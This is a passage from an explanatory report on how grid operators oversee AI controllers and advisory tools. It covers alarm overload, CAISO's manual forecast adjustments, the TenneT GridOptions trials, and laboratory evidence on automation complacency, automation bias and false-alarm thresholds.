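Published alarm counts for grid control rooms are hard to find, so it is unclear how close these rooms come to the limits. Afzal and colleagues heard alarms throughout their sessions but reported no rate. Each alarm had its own sound, and AEMO had added the sounds over the years with little system, so operators had to memorize them. Fallon also describes alarms as a problem for the operators in the PNNL training, and says it gets worse when staff rotate between workstations. He suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

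The nearest comparison is the control room for a rail network's electricity supply. *Alarm handling for health monitoring* (Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) examined how staff there dealt with alarms. According to Afzal and colleagues' summary, both too much and too little information slowed staff in diagnosing faults and clearing the alarms.

Cutting alarms is therefore hard to do well. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA 191 may mean removing about nine in ten alarms, and that companies struggle to do this without reducing operators' awareness of the plant. Stanton's review of earlier attempts found less benefit than engineers had expected, apparently because operators lost information they needed. At Sizewell, operators were used to frequent alarms and resisted a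 reduction.

AI controllers would add very few alarms to the operator's total. The winning agent in the 2021 grid competition raised less than one a day, compared with the 150 a day considered acceptable under ISA-18.2. But a controller is most likely to raise an alarm when the grid is in trouble, which is also when many other alarms go off. An alarm raised before a line fails gives the operator more time and reaches her before the others. One raised afterwards needs a separate place on the screen, or she may not find it in time.

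### Do operators improve an uncertain forecast?

Calling an operator about an uncertain forecast is useful only if she has information that the model lacks. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) provides the most detailed record of operators changing forecasts by hand. Its market software plans generation about an hour ahead, then again every 15 minutes and every five minutes. Before each calculation, operators can add megawatts to the demand forecast or subtract them.

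According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), written by its market monitor, operators mostly raised the evening forecasts. In the hour before 19:00, they added an average of about 1,400 megawatts in the 15-minute market but only 430 in the five-minute market. The difference helped raise prices in the 15-minute market. CAISO's adjustments in that market were unusually large and frequent compared with those of other operators in the western United States.

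Operators were probably adding a safety margin, not just correcting errors in expected demand. Both forecasts are for the same hour, so error corrections alone should have been similar for both. Some of the gap could arise because the later forecast is more accurate, but if the earlier one were nearly 1,000 megawatts too low on an average evening, engineers could easily correct it in the software. The monitor says operators make the adjustments to allow for inaccuracies in the models and to keep spare capacity that can increase its output quickly, which California needs in the evening, when solar power fades.

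Suppose the operator in the city example expects demand of 8,000 megawatts but enters 8,400 so that the software keeps more plants ready. If demand turns out to be 8,000, her entry looks like a 400-megawatt forecast error, although it may have been a sensible precaution. The size of an adjustment therefore doesn't show whether the operator is a good forecaster. To find out, researchers would need the original forecast, the adjusted forecast and actual demand for every interval. They would also need to know whether the operator meant to correct the forecast or add a margin.

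Some of the largest adjustments are consistent with people stepping in when models perform poorly. Midday adjustments of 2,500 megawatts or more occurred mainly on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May. A controller might usefully request an operator's input on such days, but an operator worried about a shortage would add megawatts whether or not she had better information.

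The routine adjustments look more like a gap in the software. They grew sharply in 2017, but by 2025 their evening peak was about 400 megawatts lower than in the two previous years. CAISO credits better market processes for the reduction and says it has lowered costs (*Market performance and planning forum*, 2026). However, the largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 megawatts in 2024 to 770 in 2025. When operators make the same change every day, engineers should generally build it into the forecast or buy the reserve openly. A controller that asked an operator to approve the change each evening would waste the operator's time.

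After the day-ahead market closes, staff also adjust how much generation to commit. CAISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance* (2026), a set of slides on the same findings, shows that staff set these adjustments to cover the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty in net load (demand minus wind and solar output) on only 4% of days. In Australia, by contrast, the 95% confidence level applies every day to forecasts for the next 72 hours.

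The manual margins that two operators added during Winter Storm Elliott reduced their errors, but almost any upward adjustment would have helped that week. A fair test would include days when demand was lower than expected.

### Trials of AI advice with grid staff

In 2022 PNNL tested a method for evaluating ACAT, an early AI assistant for grid operators. ACAT used a neural network to recommend actions when a simulation showed that losing a piece of equipment would overload the grid. The method, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), combined measures of trust, workload and usability. Only one person took part, so the study could give the developers useful feedback but could not show how operators in general respond to such advice.

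TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has put an AI advisory tool called GridOptions in its control room. It checks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead, which occurs when lines carry more power than they safely can, and suggests ways to relieve it by changing connections at substations. Operators see several strategies with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The designers hope this will discourage both blind acceptance and automatic rejection. Operators make all the decisions and carry them out.

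*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. The researchers, several of whom work for TenneT, first took each operator through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours or opening the drawing of a substation. Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked questions only about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often. No one failed a task, and the average score was 90 out of 100.

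This part of the study measured only how well operators used the software. An operator could complete all 11 tasks and still choose a poor strategy for the grid. The researchers did not compare operators' decisions with and without the tool, so the results don't show whether the tool reduces overloads or saves time.

Most of the other results are the operators' opinions. The eight operators' answers to a questionnaire on trust and acceptance averaged 69 out of 100. They had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on AI but positive about its potential to support their work. Three of them then used GridOptions freely on a few larger tasks and rated its usability at 92 and its workload at zero.

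The researchers had chosen two of those three for their excellent results in the first test, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. Each operator also worked alone with the researchers on a small number of tasks. The workload score therefore suggests that GridOptions is easy for a practised user in a quiet session, but it is weak evidence of how easy the tool would be to use during a drill like the Tasmanian bushfire.

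The recordings of these three operators are more informative than their ratings. Viebahn and colleagues had expected a sequence of 20 steps, from deciding to check the next day for congestion to viewing the exact switching actions. The operators followed it almost perfectly, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps, opening the substation drawing and checking the actions. The researchers explain that the operators already knew which actions were needed. Skipping the check is a sensible shortcut for an expert, but it is also how automation complacency would begin. Only a test in which the displayed action was sometimes wrong could distinguish expertise from complacency.

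GridOptions also differs from the controllers discussed so far in that operators decide when to open it. It doesn't interrupt them, so the study can't show how they would respond to an alert or approval request in the middle of other work.

### Adding alerts to the adviser

In a later TenneT study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) looked at how such a tool might call the operator. They held two sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. The operators' decisions depended strongly on the time available and on how uncertain the forecast was, the same trade-off that makes it hard in theory to time a handover.

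Koster and colleagues propose a different way of working for each stage. The day before, the operator and the AI explore several weather scenarios without committing to a plan. During the day, they build a set of actions to take step by step as the forecast becomes clearer. In real time, the AI warns of an urgent problem, and the operator tells it which region to focus on and how quickly an action must take effect. The AI then calculates options, and the operator picks one.

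In the city example, an alert sent the day before could prompt the operator to think about a hot evening, while one sent at 16:30 would need to contain a specific question about the gas plant. A single message used at both times would be either too vague at 16:30 or premature the day before.

The proposed daytime workflow also includes a useful escalation threshold. After the operator accepts a plan, she tells the software to keep testing it against new forecasts and to alert her when conditions exceed the plan's limits. She would then know why the alert came and what it affects, which would be much harder to tell from a general warning that the AI's confidence is low. However, such an alert covers only problems that the plan anticipated. Koster and colleagues designed screens for this way of working but did not test them with operators.

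Both TenneT studies received money from AI4REALNET, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant. The project plans more extensive trials. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research website, covers the year to September 2025, by which time the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for testing AI in power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project also plans to measure operators' workload and trust, and to use software that simulates cyberattacks and equipment failures. The report gives no results from trials with operators, so it doesn't show whether the AI helps.

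### Testing the response to wrong advice

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include situations in which the AI gave a less than ideal solution. This gap matters because keeping an operator in charge of an AI adviser protects the grid only if she notices bad advice. A tool could score well on usability and trust because it makes bad advice easy to accept.

A better trial would give operators the same simulated emergencies with and without the AI. In some of the runs with the AI, the researchers would plant a flawed recommendation, such as sending power over a line that is out for maintenance. They would count overloads and needless actions, and time each decision. They would also run a busy version of each emergency, with other alarms sounding and colleagues asking questions, because distracted operators may miss errors they would catch in a quiet room.

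The small number of grid operators makes such a trial difficult. If each of TenneT's eight users faced one flawed recommendation and all rejected it, the result would still be statistically compatible with an acceptance rate as high as 31%. TenneT could not add participants, because only those eight people used the tool. Testing each person four times would lower the figure to about 9%, assuming the responses were independent. But operators who had caught one planted error would probably watch for the next, just as AEMO's staff were already looking for trouble when their drill began.

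## Laboratory experiments on complacency and false alarms

Psychologists have tested for decades how people respond when automation goes wrong, using simpler tasks than grid control. In a laboratory they can recruit dozens of people, make the automation fail on a schedule and count how many notice. Because few participants have run anything like a power grid, the experiments are better evidence of how people shift their attention around automation than of how often a grid operator would miss a failure.

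### Why steady automation is the hardest to watch

In the standard experiment, automation handles one task and sometimes fails while the participant does others. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

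Reliability was the share of malfunctions that the automation detected. It stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Each ten-minute period had 16 malfunctions, of which the automation missed two at the higher level and seven at the lower.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those whose automation had changing reliability caught roughly four-fifths. People who watched the gauges without any automation detected over 70% of malfunctions, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

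The likely explanation is that people use their experience of the automation to decide how often to check it. If it behaves the same way for 20 minutes, they settle into a routine and attend to the tasks that visibly need them. If it gets worse every so often, they have a reason to keep checking. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability, so they could see the failures, but in the harder condition they were mostly looking elsewhere.

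Eye-tracking studies support this explanation. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, cite several in which the people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task. Other researchers moved that task to the centre of the screen, but this did not help. Repositioning the automated controller's display is therefore unlikely to solve the problem in a control room.

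This is a problem for grid control, because any utility would want a controller that performs equally well every day, and such a controller resembles the constant condition.

### When there is nothing else to do

The participants who did well with a single task saw a malfunction about every 40 seconds, so their results may not apply to a grid operator on a quiet night, even though that operator also has few competing tasks. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested less frequent malfunctions. Sixteen people from a French aerospace laboratory watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes on each of two days. The drone met a group of obstacles every 45 seconds on average. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 cases on one day and in only five on the other.

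About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking. The share of answers that were unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on this share, although participants trusted the worse autopilot less. When their minds wandered, participants rated the work as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which suggests that they were less engaged with it.

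Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, but the result suggests that distrust does not keep an idle operator alert, and that time on watch is a separate problem from complacency. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues describes similar findings with professionals. Airline pilots in a simulator thought more about unrelated matters when the level of automation was higher and they did not interact with it. Air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic were slower to answer questions about it.

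Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in much the same position, and the evidence is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe some studies in which automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload and others in which workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some of the studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more.

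### Following wrong advice

Automation can fail by giving no advice when it should, or by giving wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias. An operator who periodically checks the gauges for problems the automation missed may still approve its recommendation to run the wrong plant.

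In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. According to the review, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, which weakens the common assumption that a second person in the control room will catch what the first one misses.

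AI advice can mislead experts too. In a German experiment (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 45%.

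### More automation, worse failures

The degree of automation is how much of a job the automation does. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* illustrates this with alarms. An alarm that only signals that something is wrong has a low degree of automation, one that names the problem has a higher degree, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still. Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

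The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, restate and defend its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment on each measure and calculated how closely the ranking matched the degree of automation. A value of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step up.

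| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These values measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, not its size, so −0.34 could come from small or disastrous losses.

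The effect was much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only gives information with automation that also chooses an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This would be a reason to design escalation so that the controller shows the operator the risk and the options but leaves the choice to her, as TenneT's GridOptions tool does.

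The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is limited because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after the automation stopped, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. These two laboratory experiments suggest that the choice of action is an important boundary, but they are too few for a designer to treat it as established.

### What false alarms do and what missed alarms do

A badly set escalation threshold can produce too many false alarms or too many misses, and people react differently to each. Researchers distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, so that people respond slowly or not at all, while misses should reduce reliance, so that people watch the raw data themselves.

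In two experiments with simulated drones, participants flew a route, searched for targets and monitored the drone's systems with an imperfect alarm. When the alarm had low reliability, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures. Misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants spent their time watching the gauges. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked eye movements in a similar simulation in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They compared pilots who had no alarm, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The results were consistent with this difference between false alarms and misses.

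Later experiments found the distinction less clear. In several, misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. In another, misses mainly affected reliance and false alarms mainly affected compliance, though each also slightly affected the other response. False alarms probably have the wider effect because operators notice every one, whereas they may never learn of a miss that caused no harm. Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tested a different explanation, that people tend to agree with automation that is about as inclined to raise alarms as they are, but found no such tendency in a simulated baggage check.

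The earlier formula for when an alert is worth sending includes the harm from false alarms but omits one harm from misses. An operator who no longer trusts the controller to alert her to problems does part of its monitoring herself, all day, whether or not it sends an alert.

### Why one threshold cannot fix both

Suppose a controller gives every five-minute interval a danger score. In normal intervals the scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and before a failure they follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, a score of 1 could come from either. The controller sends an alert whenever the score is above its threshold:

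| Threshold | False alarms, share of normal intervals | Misses, share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% |

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Only better information reduces both, because it moves the curves apart. If scores before a failure were centred on 3, a threshold of 1.5 would make both error rates 7%. Engineers who are receiving complaints about false alarms will probably raise the threshold first, because they can do that in an afternoon, whereas improving the forecast may take a year.

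Some alarms are so unreliable that people would do better without them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the limit at a reliability of around 75% and reports that people may keep depending on an aid even below it. It cites a synthesis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which put the limit at about 70%.

These limits are not safe to use in a control room, because laboratory reliability is usually measured on tasks in which failures are common. When failures are rare, an alarm can exceed these limits and still have such a high share of false alerts that operators learn to ignore it. The detector in the earlier base-rate example was right in 95% of all intervals, far above either limit, yet fewer than 2% of its alerts were true.

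### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

A graded alarm shows the operator how likely a failure is, not only whether the score is above one threshold. Suppose the detector from the base-rate example has two grades, and failures still occur in one of every 1,000 intervals. The urgent grade catches 60% of failures and gives a false alert in only 0.1% of normal intervals. The mild grade catches another 30% of failures and gives a false alert in 4.9% of normal intervals.

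The operator then gets an urgent alert about once every two days, and more than a third of these are true. She also gets about 14 mild alerts a day, of which fewer than one in 100 is true. The controller has no more information than before and sends the same total number of alerts, but with a single grade she couldn't tell the urgent ones from the rest. The mild alerts could appear silently on a screen for her to check when she has time.

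Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in 1988. People tracked a moving target while making decisions about a separate set of numbers, with an alarm that had either two levels or four. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention between the tasks, and they used the likelihoods the levels conveyed in their decisions. The benefit depends on calibration, though. If the urgent level is correct only 2% of the time, people will stop trusting it as quickly as they would any other alarm.

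Australia's three warning levels look like a graded alarm, but a level 2 declaration doesn't tell a power company how likely the shortage is.

### Three remedies that researchers have tested

Exposing people to an aid's failures during training can reduce complacency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. Participants generally checked too little of the relevant information before accepting a recommendation, but those who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more. People who later followed a wrong recommendation tended to have checked the least.

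This can be reconciled with the review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias if experiencing a failure works better than hearing about one, and if it reduces the bias without removing it. Bahner and her colleagues claimed no more than that. Drills for grid operators should therefore include some in which the automated controller is wrong, as well as the usual line failures and storms.

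A second remedy is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the flight simulation with the gauges again, in three 30-minute sessions. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the gauges manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they detected significantly more failures than participants whose automation had run throughout. The manual period worked equally well whether it was given to everyone or only to participants who were doing badly.

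The experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show whether operators would need one every hour or every month. Manual control of a real grid also has risks. A utility could get some of the benefit more safely by having operators write their own plan for the grid on a hot evening before they see the controller's.

Of the remedies for complacency, displaying the automation's confidence is the closest to an escalation threshold. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested such a display with 30 pilots in a simulator, using an aid that gave advice on ice building up on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changes had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is encouraging because the participants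 were professionals and the study measured how well they flew. Explaining an aid's behaviour may also help, since Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that complacency is more likely without an explanation.

A confidence display can only be as accurate as the estimate behind it. In the city example with the hidden forecast error, the display would have shown a risk far below the true one, and an operator who trusted it would have been worse off than with no display.

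There is less evidence so far for choosing operators who are less prone to complacency. Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire on attitudes to monitoring and tested it online with 475 people, who did no actual monitoring but said how often they would check automation in imagined situations. The correlation between these answers and their questionnaire scores had a magnitude of 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation.

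### Is complacency just good sense?

Moray and Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. Because attention is limited, a sensible operator checks a reliable system rarely and will occasionally miss a failure, so a miss doesn't prove that the operator was at fault. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have checked and find that they checked less often. Merritt and colleagues similarly argue that it is circular to infer complacency from the error it is supposed to explain.

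The best checking rate follows from a short calculation. Suppose a check costs a, failures occur at a rate f per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs d. An operator who checks every T minutes notices a failure after T/2 minutes on average. Her total cost per minute is

a/T + f × d × T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2a / (f × d))

Suppose a check takes a minute from other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing 30 minutes of work. If the controller fails once every ten hours, the operator should check about every six minutes. If it improves and fails once every 1,000 hours, she should check about once an hour. A failure would then go unnoticed for half an hour on average. In the city example, that was all the time she had to decide on the gas plant, so the plant would start too late even though she had checked as often as she should.

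Part of the objection is clearly right. If operators check rarely because checking rarely makes sense, telling them to be more vigilant will achieve little, so designers need to have the controller alert them when the usual rate no longer applies. On a day of record heat, f may be 100 times higher than normal, and the formula then shortens the best interval between checks from an hour to six minutes. An alert that conditions are unusual gives the operator a reason to check more often, even if the controller can't predict what will go wrong.

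But sensible checking does not explain all of the experimental results. In the 1993 study, the automation missed two or seven malfunctions in ten minutes, depending on its reliability. If the groups were of equal size, it failed equally often on average in the constant and changing conditions. If participants had set their checking rate by how often the automation failed, they should have done about equally well in both conditions, but they did not. A defender of Moray and Inagaki could answer that changing reliability is a reason to check more. That answer works less well for the process-control experiment, where the researchers knew what information a person needed to verify each recommendation, and participants often accepted recommendations without viewing all of that information.

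### From students to control rooms

Researchers still dispute how far these results apply to grid operators. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military staff on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation stopped, and it found no effect of the degree of automation on this or any other measure.

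In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the lumberjack effect in a more realistic experiment, in which licensed nuclear crews followed procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different degrees of automated support. The crews' awareness of the situation increased with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts a decrease, and they handled failures no worse.

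Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support system itself fails. In the study, the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close, while the support system kept working. A system designed to help crews manage faults should help in that situation. With only eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to reveal a difference. Its awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. When the crews rated their own experience, they reported more of the out-of-the-loop problem with more automation.

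The reply is convincing about the experiment, but it doesn't fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning identified. Wickens and colleagues themselves describe the effect in real work settings as an open question. An experiment would answer it if licensed crews worked with a reliable support system for several sessions and the system then recommended a wrong step.

There is some evidence that results from novices can carry over to professional operators. The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks. It then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, and the results supported the earlier findings. The research covered ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show that novices and professionals respond alike when automation fails.

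The experiments differ from real grid operation more in how often the automation fails than in who the participants are. Even the better automation in the 1993 experiment missed 12 malfunctions an hour. An operator who works 160 hours a month with a controller that fails once a month would see failures about 1,900 times less often. Laboratory results suggest that people check less when failures are rarer, so complacency on a real grid could be worse than in the experiments. On the other hand, grid operators train for years, know that a mistake could black out a city and often have colleagues beside them. No experiment has measured the combined effect of these influences over months of uneventful shifts.
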